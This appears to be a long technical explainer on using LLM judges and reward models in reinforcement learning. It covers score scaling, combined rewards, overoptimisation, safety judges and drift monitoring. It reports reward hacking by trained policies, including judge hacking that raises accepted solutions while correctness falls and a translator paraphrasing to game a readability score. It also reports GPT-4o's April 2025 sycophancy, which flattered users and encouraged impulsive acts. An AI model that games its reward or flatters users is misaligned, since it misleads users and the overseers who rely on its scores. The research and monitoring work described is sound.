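A uniform shift in the judge's scores also matters if some rewards don't come from the judge. Lambert mentions that it is common to give a fixed penalty to answers that exceed the length limit, without running the reward model on them. Suppose such an answer always gets 1. If a new judge scores everything a point lower, a weak but complete answer that used to get 2 will only tie with it.

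Fixed thresholds have larger effects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The judge accepted an answer if its estimated probability of being correct was above a threshold.

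Suppose the policy answers "Rome" twice and "I don't know" twice. If the judge accepts "Rome", the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and training reinforces "Rome". If the judge rejects it, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and training reinforces "I don't know". A small difference in the judge's score can decide which answer is reinforced. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting it accepted only answers above 98%.

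Yue and Vance used this judge with three thresholds. They then asked the trained models for the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that had not appeared in training. The table shows how many of the capitals each model had known before training but now refused to give.

| Judge's threshold | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default (probability of 0.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts half of the untrained model's answers | 88% | 15% |
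| Accepts 35% of the untrained model's answers | 98% | 82% |

With a fixed threshold, a judge that became less confident about every answer would have much the same effect. But strictness alone explains only part of the damage. When the researchers rejected answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of "I don't know" as the strictest judges, Llama refused to name 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%. The rest of the loss came from the judges' lower confidence in answers about former states.

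Whether a uniform shift in the judge's scores affects training can depend on how training penalizes length. If training subtracts a fixed penalty from the judge's score for a long answer, the shift cancels out, but halving the spread of the judge's scores doubles the penalty's weight relative to the judge. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which an answer earns a bonus for brevity only if its main score reaches a threshold. If a judge gives the main score, a uniform shift changes which answers qualify.

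Other training methods respond differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, compares each reward with the output of a value function, a model trained to predict rewards. If a more lenient judge is introduced in the middle of a run, every answer should score better than predicted until the value function adjusts. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the group-relative method, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A uniform shift has no effect there either, but a judge that doubles the gaps between scores doubles the advantages. In a method that makes no comparison, a uniform shift changes every update. Its effect averages out over many samples, but it can make training less stable.

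### Judges that barely separate answers

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. If a judge did this with a policy's answers, and each score were independent of the others, about three quarters of groups of four would have identical scores (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75). The policy would learn nothing from those groups if the judge's score were the only reward. If the reward also included another signal, that signal alone would determine the differences in reward within those groups. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works.

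A change in the form of the verdict can affect resolution too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, they led to a better policy on seven of eight tests, although the gains were small. With the weaker judge, they did so on only three of eight. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings the researchers checked, so a team that chose that judge's format by accuracy would have picked the one that trained slightly worse policies.

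Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that poor separation can slow training no matter how accurate the reward model is. They measured separation by the variance of the rewards. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that time.

One experiment used a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but squeezed its scores close together, with a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one that had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The training method didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation; doing so would probably have undone much of the squeezing. The advantage of the less accurate models can also be temporary, because a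 policy trained against them for long enough may start to exploit their errors.

### How a new signal can outvote an old one

Developers often combine several signals by multiplying each by a weight and adding them up:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

They then apply the group-relative rule to the total. Suppose the shop's main judge has a weight of 1, and the shop adds a second signal with a weight of 0.5. The second signal is a score from 0 to 10 for how likely customers are to give the reply a thumbs-up.

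| Reply | Main judge | Predicted approval | Total | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: plain, mentions the order number | 4 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| B and C: ordinary | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A: flattering, omits the order number | 2 | 8 | 6.0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |

The main judge's scores and weight are unchanged, but training now reinforces the reply that the main judge scored lowest. The approval scores are three times as spread out as the main judge's, which more than makes up for their smaller weight.

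*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each signal affects the advantage. If the signals are unrelated, a signal's correlation with the advantage equals the weighted signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If a developer has been using one signal alone, with a standard deviation of 1, and adds an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 5, the total's standard deviation becomes √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. The old signal's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 1 / 5.1, or about 0.20.

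When two signals tend to disagree, as in the shop's table, the old signal's correlation can become negative. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that signals that tend to agree increase each other's influence. Several new signals that all favour pleasing answers could therefore together outweigh a main signal, even if each is too weak to do so alone.

Rescaling is harmless for a single judge but can change the order of answers under a combined reward. If the shop converted its approval score to a scale from 0 to 5 and left the weight at 0.5, the totals would be 4.5 for reply D, 4.25 for B and C, and 4.0 for A, so training would favour reply D again.

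Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Training raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, apparently because the readability score varied more. In one published example, the trained model paraphrased the English instead of translating it into Japanese, and the output received a readability score of 0.99.

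The researchers addressed this by applying the group-relative formula to each signal separately before adding the results. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the new translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for translations from the usual method. Applying the formula separately protects a signal against changes in another signal's scale, but each added signal still reduces the others' influence on the advantage. Each signal's correlation with the advantage is 0.71 when there are two equally weighted, uncorrelated signals, and 0.58 when there are three.

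Changing a reward's weight can also have less effect than a team expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a difficult test by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25. The model learned to write short answers at almost any weight because this was much easier to learn than writing correct ones.

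### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which new signals seem to have outweighed an old one. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

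According to OpenAI, its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of users on the existing one. The users given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it.

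The company weighed its testers' unease against good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so this one probably had the same weakness as the new reward. If training on users' ratings had made the model agreeable, ratings from other users were unlikely to expose the problem.

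The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

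OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal's check on sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

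This explanation fits the arithmetic of combined rewards, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward weights or the training rule. It also includes no training runs with one change left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

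### A reward for one personality

The problem with GPT-4o became obvious within days, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that took the company months to trace, partly because it didn't cause a sudden drop in a test score.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits. It found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these were harmless metaphors, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality users could select that came with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many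 per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher. Under a training rule that compares answers to the same prompt, even a slight preference like this can make a word more common with each policy update.

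OpenAI had applied the reward only to prompts that asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt. It doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test, so another cause may have contributed.

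The habit also spread through reused outputs. Developers often train a model to imitate text written by a model, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the data for this stage of GPT-5.5's training. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

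### Equally accurate judges can train different models

A team that replaces its reward model will probably check that the new one is as accurate as the old one, but equally accurate reward models can still prefer different outputs. In an early demonstration of this, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. These differed only in their random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. On one summarisation task, the largest models were all about 71% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different seeds in the first stage of training each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the reward models increased the disagreement between them.

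Averaging five reward models improved the results, especially if the models had differed since the first stage of training, but it did not remove preferences that most of them shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half with three of the individual models, and also with the average of all five. Only 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists.

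Judges that write out their reasoning can differ in the same way. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model built for judging, and used Gemini 3 Pro to check how often their correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Unsound reasons: Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons: RRM-32B |
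|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

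Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to unsound reasons behind the judges' verdicts. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge could earn a high reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Two judges are too few to establish this explanation, but another result supports it. Judges that the researchers trained to get both the verdict and the reason right produced better policies.

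Errors can also do more damage if they fall on one kind of question. In an experiment by Yue and Vance, twelve of the 750 training questions were about capitals of former states, and Llama could already answer them. They used a fixed set of verdicts that accepted as many answers as a correct answer key would, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve questions. When they accepted all twelve answers, the trained model refused 5% of the questions about other former-state capitals that it could answer before training. When they rejected all twelve, it refused 90%. In both cases, the model answered "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of all test questions, so a team that watched only this overall rate would have missed the change.

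The model could still name most of the capitals. In a similar run, when the researchers prevented it from answering "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

Isolated errors had much less effect. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy memorised that answer to that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. However, the experiments on capitals used short factual questions and fairly small models, and nobody has shown the same effect in longer, open-ended answers.

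General benchmarks are a weak guide to these differences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the policy it would train much less well than its accuracy on the prompts used in training did. *RewardBench 2* reports a similar weakness in other benchmarks, which predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers but not how well it trains a policy. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another, so a judge that trained last year's chatbot well may train its successor less well.

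Changing the judge can change a policy's behaviour without changing its overall quality. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same starting model on the same questions and rubrics with three judges, and the resulting policies were about equally good. However, the judge built on Claude Sonnet gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

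## Can a judge become unreliable without being changed?

An unchanged judge can become less accurate because the answers it grades change. New models write answers unlike those the judge learned from, and a policy trained against a judge can drift towards answers that the judge overrates.

### Judges trained on older answers

Singh and colleagues tested whether judges trained on answers from older models can grade answers from newer ones. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The older models answered 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems correctly, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Most of the newer models were also larger, so the study tests the effect of stronger answers as much as the effect of time.

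Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained three models as judges, each with three methods. They trained two versions of every judge, one on older answers and one on newer answers.

A version of Mistral Small 24B trained on older answers scored 71.4% on older answers to new mathematics problems but 65.2% on newer answers. The version trained on newer answers scored 71.1% on newer answers and 68.5% on older ones. The table shows three measures that Singh and colleagues define for such comparisons, in percentage points, for the nine mathematics judges.

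| Measure | Definition | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Old judge's accuracy on newer answers, minus its accuracy on older answers | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Retrained judge's accuracy on newer answers, minus the old judge's | 4.1 | 0.3 to 7.6 |
| BackCompatibility | Retrained judge's accuracy on older answers, minus the old judge's | −1.1 | −3.3 to 2.1 |

The negative FutureProof scores don't prove that the judges' training was out of date. Before any training as judges, the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on newer answers, probably because mistakes in stronger answers are harder to spot. A team that prompts a general-purpose model to act as a judge could therefore see a similar fall.

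RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges trained on newer answers did slightly worse on older answers on average, so the newer answers were not just better training material in general. On MMLU-Pro, however, retraining added only 1.3 to 4.4 points on newer answers, and the retrained judges did about as well as the old judges on older answers, or slightly better.

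A team could also train its existing judge further on newer answers. When Singh and colleagues tried this with three judges, accuracy on newer answers rose by 3.3 points for one and 0.7 points for another, and did not change for the third. All three remained about 4 points behind the judges trained from scratch. These full results contradict their claim that, for two of the three judges, extra training worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch.

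New questions can reduce a judge's accuracy more than new answers do. The best judge in the study scored 81.3% on new answers to questions it had seen in training, but 71.1% on questions it had not seen. Before training, the same model did equally well on both sets. The online shop could have this problem if it trained a judge on questions about headphones and then started selling furniture.

### Policies that exploit a judge's errors

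Suppose the shop trains a reward model on short replies, where the longer ones are usually more helpful. The reward model may learn that longer is better. Training the chatbot against it will first make the replies more complete, then tediously long, while the reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

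For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the policy's distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of a model's outputs have changed. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the curve gives these scores:

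| Distance from the starting model | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.4 (the peak) |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.3 |

At a distance of 8, the policy is worse than before training.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. More preference data also helped. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

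The curve also predicts that if a team trained a fresh reward model at each of k equally spaced stages, the final gold score would rise by β × d × ln k. In the example, using two reward models instead of one would raise the score at a distance of 5 from 1.0 to 2.7. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

### How later work changed the picture

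Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains overoptimisation as a mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and those the current policy writes. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the training answers that the current policy is likely to write. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chat tasks.

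More preference data lets a team train a policy further, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the possible improvement and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The KL divergence a team can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest case, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the safe divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

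Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they got worse, but a policy trained against a prompted judge may not improve at all. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from frozen language models that judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps, with judges of three sizes from one family.

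| Judge's size (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A team that watched only the judge's verdicts would have seen progress in all three runs. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, this policy didn't detectably improve, but it didn't get worse. The larger policy gained 5.4 points with correct answers as the reward but made no clear gain with any judge. Across all combinations of judge and policy, more accurate judges accepted fewer of the new errors. The experiments used small models on one kind of task, so the rates may not apply to frontier training.

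### Safety judges used as rewards

A safety judge can supply a reward by giving higher scores to answers it considers harmless. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines this use of Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. In its setup, a verdict stands if Jev is at least 93% sure of it, and a stronger judge can check the rest, so harmful answers that Jev confidently passes never reach the stronger judge. In a test on human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

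The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with rewards based on Jev's probabilities. To measure the harm that Jev missed, they used Qwen3Guard, another safety model, which played no part in the reward. They distinguished between the share, which is the percentage of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes, and the amount, which is those answers as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts.

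The table compares two Llama runs, scaled to 10,000 answers to harmful prompts. One run used Jev's probability as the reward. The other used a yes/no reward, which was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise.

| Reward and stage of training | Harmful answers | Confidently passed by Jev | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first 50 steps | 1,030 | 148 | 14% |
| Probability, steps 150–299 | 300 | 54 | 18% |
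| Yes/no, first 50 steps | 1,710 | 241 | 14% |
| Yes/no, steps 150–299 | 1,650 | 393 | 24% |

Harm that Jev missed made up a larger share of the remaining harm in both runs. With the probability reward, this share rose even though the amount of missed harm fell by almost two thirds, because training reduced the harm that Jev could detect by an even larger fraction. The rise in share therefore doesn't by itself show that both policies had learned to exploit Jev.

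The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the safety reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As a second check, the researchers measured the amount with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and found that it fell in ten of the 11 runs.

With the yes/no reward, the amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this, because the policies still complied with fewer harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test. The rise may be partly because a yes/no reward scores an answer with a 49% probability of harm the same as one with 1%. With this reward, all eight answers to a harmful prompt got the same score 92% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability reward, so the policy had fewer prompts to learn from.

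A probability reward may not be safe with every judge. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an openly available safety model, the amount stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard. According to gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, significantly in one of them (from 0.95% to 2.01%). No person checked these answers.

In an audit of Jev, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of those 60, so the automated estimates of missed harm were probably seven to nine times too high. The audit can't confirm that the amount of missed harm fell, because it included no answers from early in training.

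The two people often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.21. In the whole sample, ten answers that Jev had confidently passed ended up with the label "harmful", but the two people never both chose that label for any of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. This might mean that stronger judges miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, or that most of the ten were borderline.

### Rechecking a judge after an update

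Jev's provider released a new version during the study. Lee and colleagues propose that after such an update, a team should rescore its full set of human-labelled answers and repeat the training test with the new version. It should also check, on 100 calibration answers, that verdicts above the confidence threshold are still at least 95% accurate. If they are, the team keeps the old threshold. If the team switches to a different judge, it should repeat everything, including the choice of threshold and the human audit.

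Updating Jev from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 changed little. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of answers, depending on the dataset, and the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 30 to 29. At the old threshold, 97.3% of confident verdicts were correct. Rescoring all 4,324 answers cost 14 cents.

The update also shows why the rule keeps the old threshold where possible. Choosing a new threshold from scratch would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two calibration answers. Fewer answers would then have gone to the stronger judge, even though Jev had hardly changed.

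The training test is more work, but for models of this size each run took only about six hours on one processor. Judge fees were about $2 for a run with the basic probability reward. The Llama runs used the old version of Jev and the Qwen runs used the new one, so the results don't isolate the update's effect on training. One minor update also can't show whether the rule would catch a harmful one.

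### Frozen judges that held up

Some frozen judges have remained accurate throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's probabilities to match the accuracy of answers from four models, then froze the judge and used it to train a different model. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't widen. In Wang's experiments, exploitation was typically well under way within 50 steps, so 100 steps should have been enough to reveal a similar problem, although the set-ups differed.

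In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a policy had adapted to its particular judge. They trained a small Qwen model to complete tasks with online tools, such as looking up when a website was registered. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Software first compared the answer with a recorded one. If the two didn't match exactly, a Qwen judge decided whether they meant the same thing.

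The researchers then regraded 15 checkpoints with two other judges, a larger Qwen model and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The learning curve kept its shape, and all three judges gave their highest score to the same checkpoint. The trained model also improved on outside tests, rising from 49% to 63% on simulated customer service for a shop. A judge has few chances to err when it has a recorded answer to check against, so this result may not extend to judges of tone or helpfulness.

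On average, the scores themselves fell 1.0 point with the larger Qwen model and rose 4.2 points with Claude. Lu and colleagues also replaced the model that simulated the tools each time, so the change of judge may not account for the whole shift.

| Checkpoint | Original judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step 99 | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Step 299 | 41.5% | 44.8% |

A team that graded step 99 with Claude and step 299 with the original judge would have seen no progress, although each judge alone shows a gain of 3 to 4 points. Freezing a judge prevents this mistake by keeping scores comparable. The scores can still lose validity, rising while the answers get worse, as they did in Wang's experiments. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore advises teams to test a trained policy independently of the reward model that trained it. The shop could do this by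 having staff regularly label a sample of its chatbot's latest replies.

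## How can a team tell whether the model or the judge has changed?

A fall in a chatbot's average score can mean that its answers are worse or that the judge has become stricter. A team can find out which by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of old answers. If those scores fall too, the judge has changed.

### Rescoring a fixed set of answers

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs that a judge scores repeatedly. Suppose the online shop saves 200 of its chatbot's replies in March, has staff mark each one from 1 to 5, and then leaves the replies and marks unchanged. The table shows the judge's average scores in March and possible averages for June.

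| | Live replies | Saved replies |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| June, if the chatbot is worse | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| June, if the judge is stricter | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| June, if the chatbot is better and the judge is stricter | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Either a worse chatbot or a stricter judge could explain the live average of 3.6. Rescoring the saved replies from March distinguishes the two cases, because later changes to the chatbot can't affect those replies. Rescoring also detects a stricter judge when the chatbot has improved enough to keep the live average steady.

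If scores on the saved replies are steady, the chatbot may be worse, or customers may be asking harder questions. The shop can check this by comparing scores within each type of question.

The shop could detect a change in the judge just by comparing the judge's old and new scores for the saved replies. The staff's marks help to show whether the change is an improvement. If staff gave the saved replies 3.4 on average, the stricter judge may be more accurate.

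### A running bet that the judge has changed

Teams that monitor live traffic want to detect a change without waiting for a monthly comparison. In Li's method, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every tenth live reply. Software then subtracts the human label from the judge's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds 1 to this gap and halves the result, so 0.5 means perfect agreement and lower numbers mean a stricter judge. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set.

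The software then places bets, with imaginary money, that the gap has moved away from the baseline. Each criterion in the rubric has two bets, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient. Every bet starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the stake on a stricter judge changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (baseline − gap))

λ is the size of the bet. The software sets it using earlier anchors only, and caps it so that the stake can never fall below zero. The bet on a more lenient judge uses gap − baseline instead.

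Suppose the shop's original judge agreed with staff on average, so the baseline is 0.5. A new judge marks every reply 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale, a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5. The gap falls to 0.45, which is 0.05 below the baseline. With λ at its cap of 2, the stake on a stricter judge grows by 10% per anchor (1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.10).

The alarm goes off when any stake reaches a threshold, which is the number of bets divided by the false-alarm rate the team will accept. Five criteria need ten bets, so a 5% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 10 / 0.05 = 200. A stake that grows by 10% per anchor passes 200 after 56 anchors. If the judge rescores an anchor after every tenth live reply, the alarm goes off after 560 live replies.

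Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, which slows the growth. If half the anchors raised the stake by 40% and the other half cut it by 20%, the average change would still be +10%. But one anchor of each kind would together multiply the stake by only 1.12 (1.4 × 0.8), so the alarm would go off after about 94 anchors, or 940 replies.

### Why a team can check the bets at any time

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so every bet is fair and the stake stays the same on average. A stake that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. If the chance were higher, a gambler could make an average profit by stopping at 200, which is impossible in a fair game. With ten bets, the chance that any stake ever reaches 200 is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This limit holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team looks,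 so statisticians call the test anytime-valid.

A z-test, a standard check of whether an average has moved further than chance would explain, has a 5% false-alarm rate each time it is used. Twenty independent checks would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checks on overlapping data aren't independent, but the risk still builds up. For this reason, the repeated z-test in Li's simulations raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot replies and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. The running bets did so on only 3% of streams of each kind.

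The bets raise fewer false alarms than the z-test but take longer to detect a change. After one change of judge, the median delay was 498 items with the bets and 130 with the z-test, although the z-test had already raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection method, with a threshold set on 60 streams in which nothing changed. It kept false alarms to 8% but detected the same change in only 8% of runs.

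### Combining two alarms into a verdict

A team also needs an alarm for its live scores. In Li's system, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger judge scores a sample. A second group of bets, one for each combination of criterion and topic, grows when live scores fall. The topics have separate bets because an overall average can hide a fault confined to one topic. When Li used one bet per criterion across all topics, the system never caught a mild single-topic fault at any of the three sampling rates tested.

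A stricter judge can also set off the live alarm, sometimes before the anchors provide enough evidence that the judge has changed. The system therefore waits after a live alarm for a set number of items, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the product. The table shows the verdicts with a guard window of 300 items.

| Live alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | No change |
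| Never | Item 1,100 | Judge |
| Item 900 | Item 1,100 | Judge |
| Item 900 | Never | Product |
| Item 900 | Item 1,300 | Product |

In the last row, the anchor alarm comes 400 items after the live alarm, which is too late for the guard window. If the judge was the cause, the verdict against the product is wrong. A longer guard window makes this mistake rarer but delays every verdict against the product.

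If both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also become worse. After this verdict, a team still has to check the product with a judge it trusts.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot replies and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each run used a stream of 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Li changed it in two ways. The first replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second kept the model but added instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

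The anchor set had 200 items, and the judge rescored one of them after every fifth live item. Li accepted a 10% false-alarm rate, which halves the threshold in the shop's example to 100. The results for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300 items.

| | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model: change caught | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| New model: median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
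| Stricter prompt: attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| Stricter prompt: median delay | 370 items | 205 items |

(The paper's text gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on summaries, but its table shows 120 runs.)

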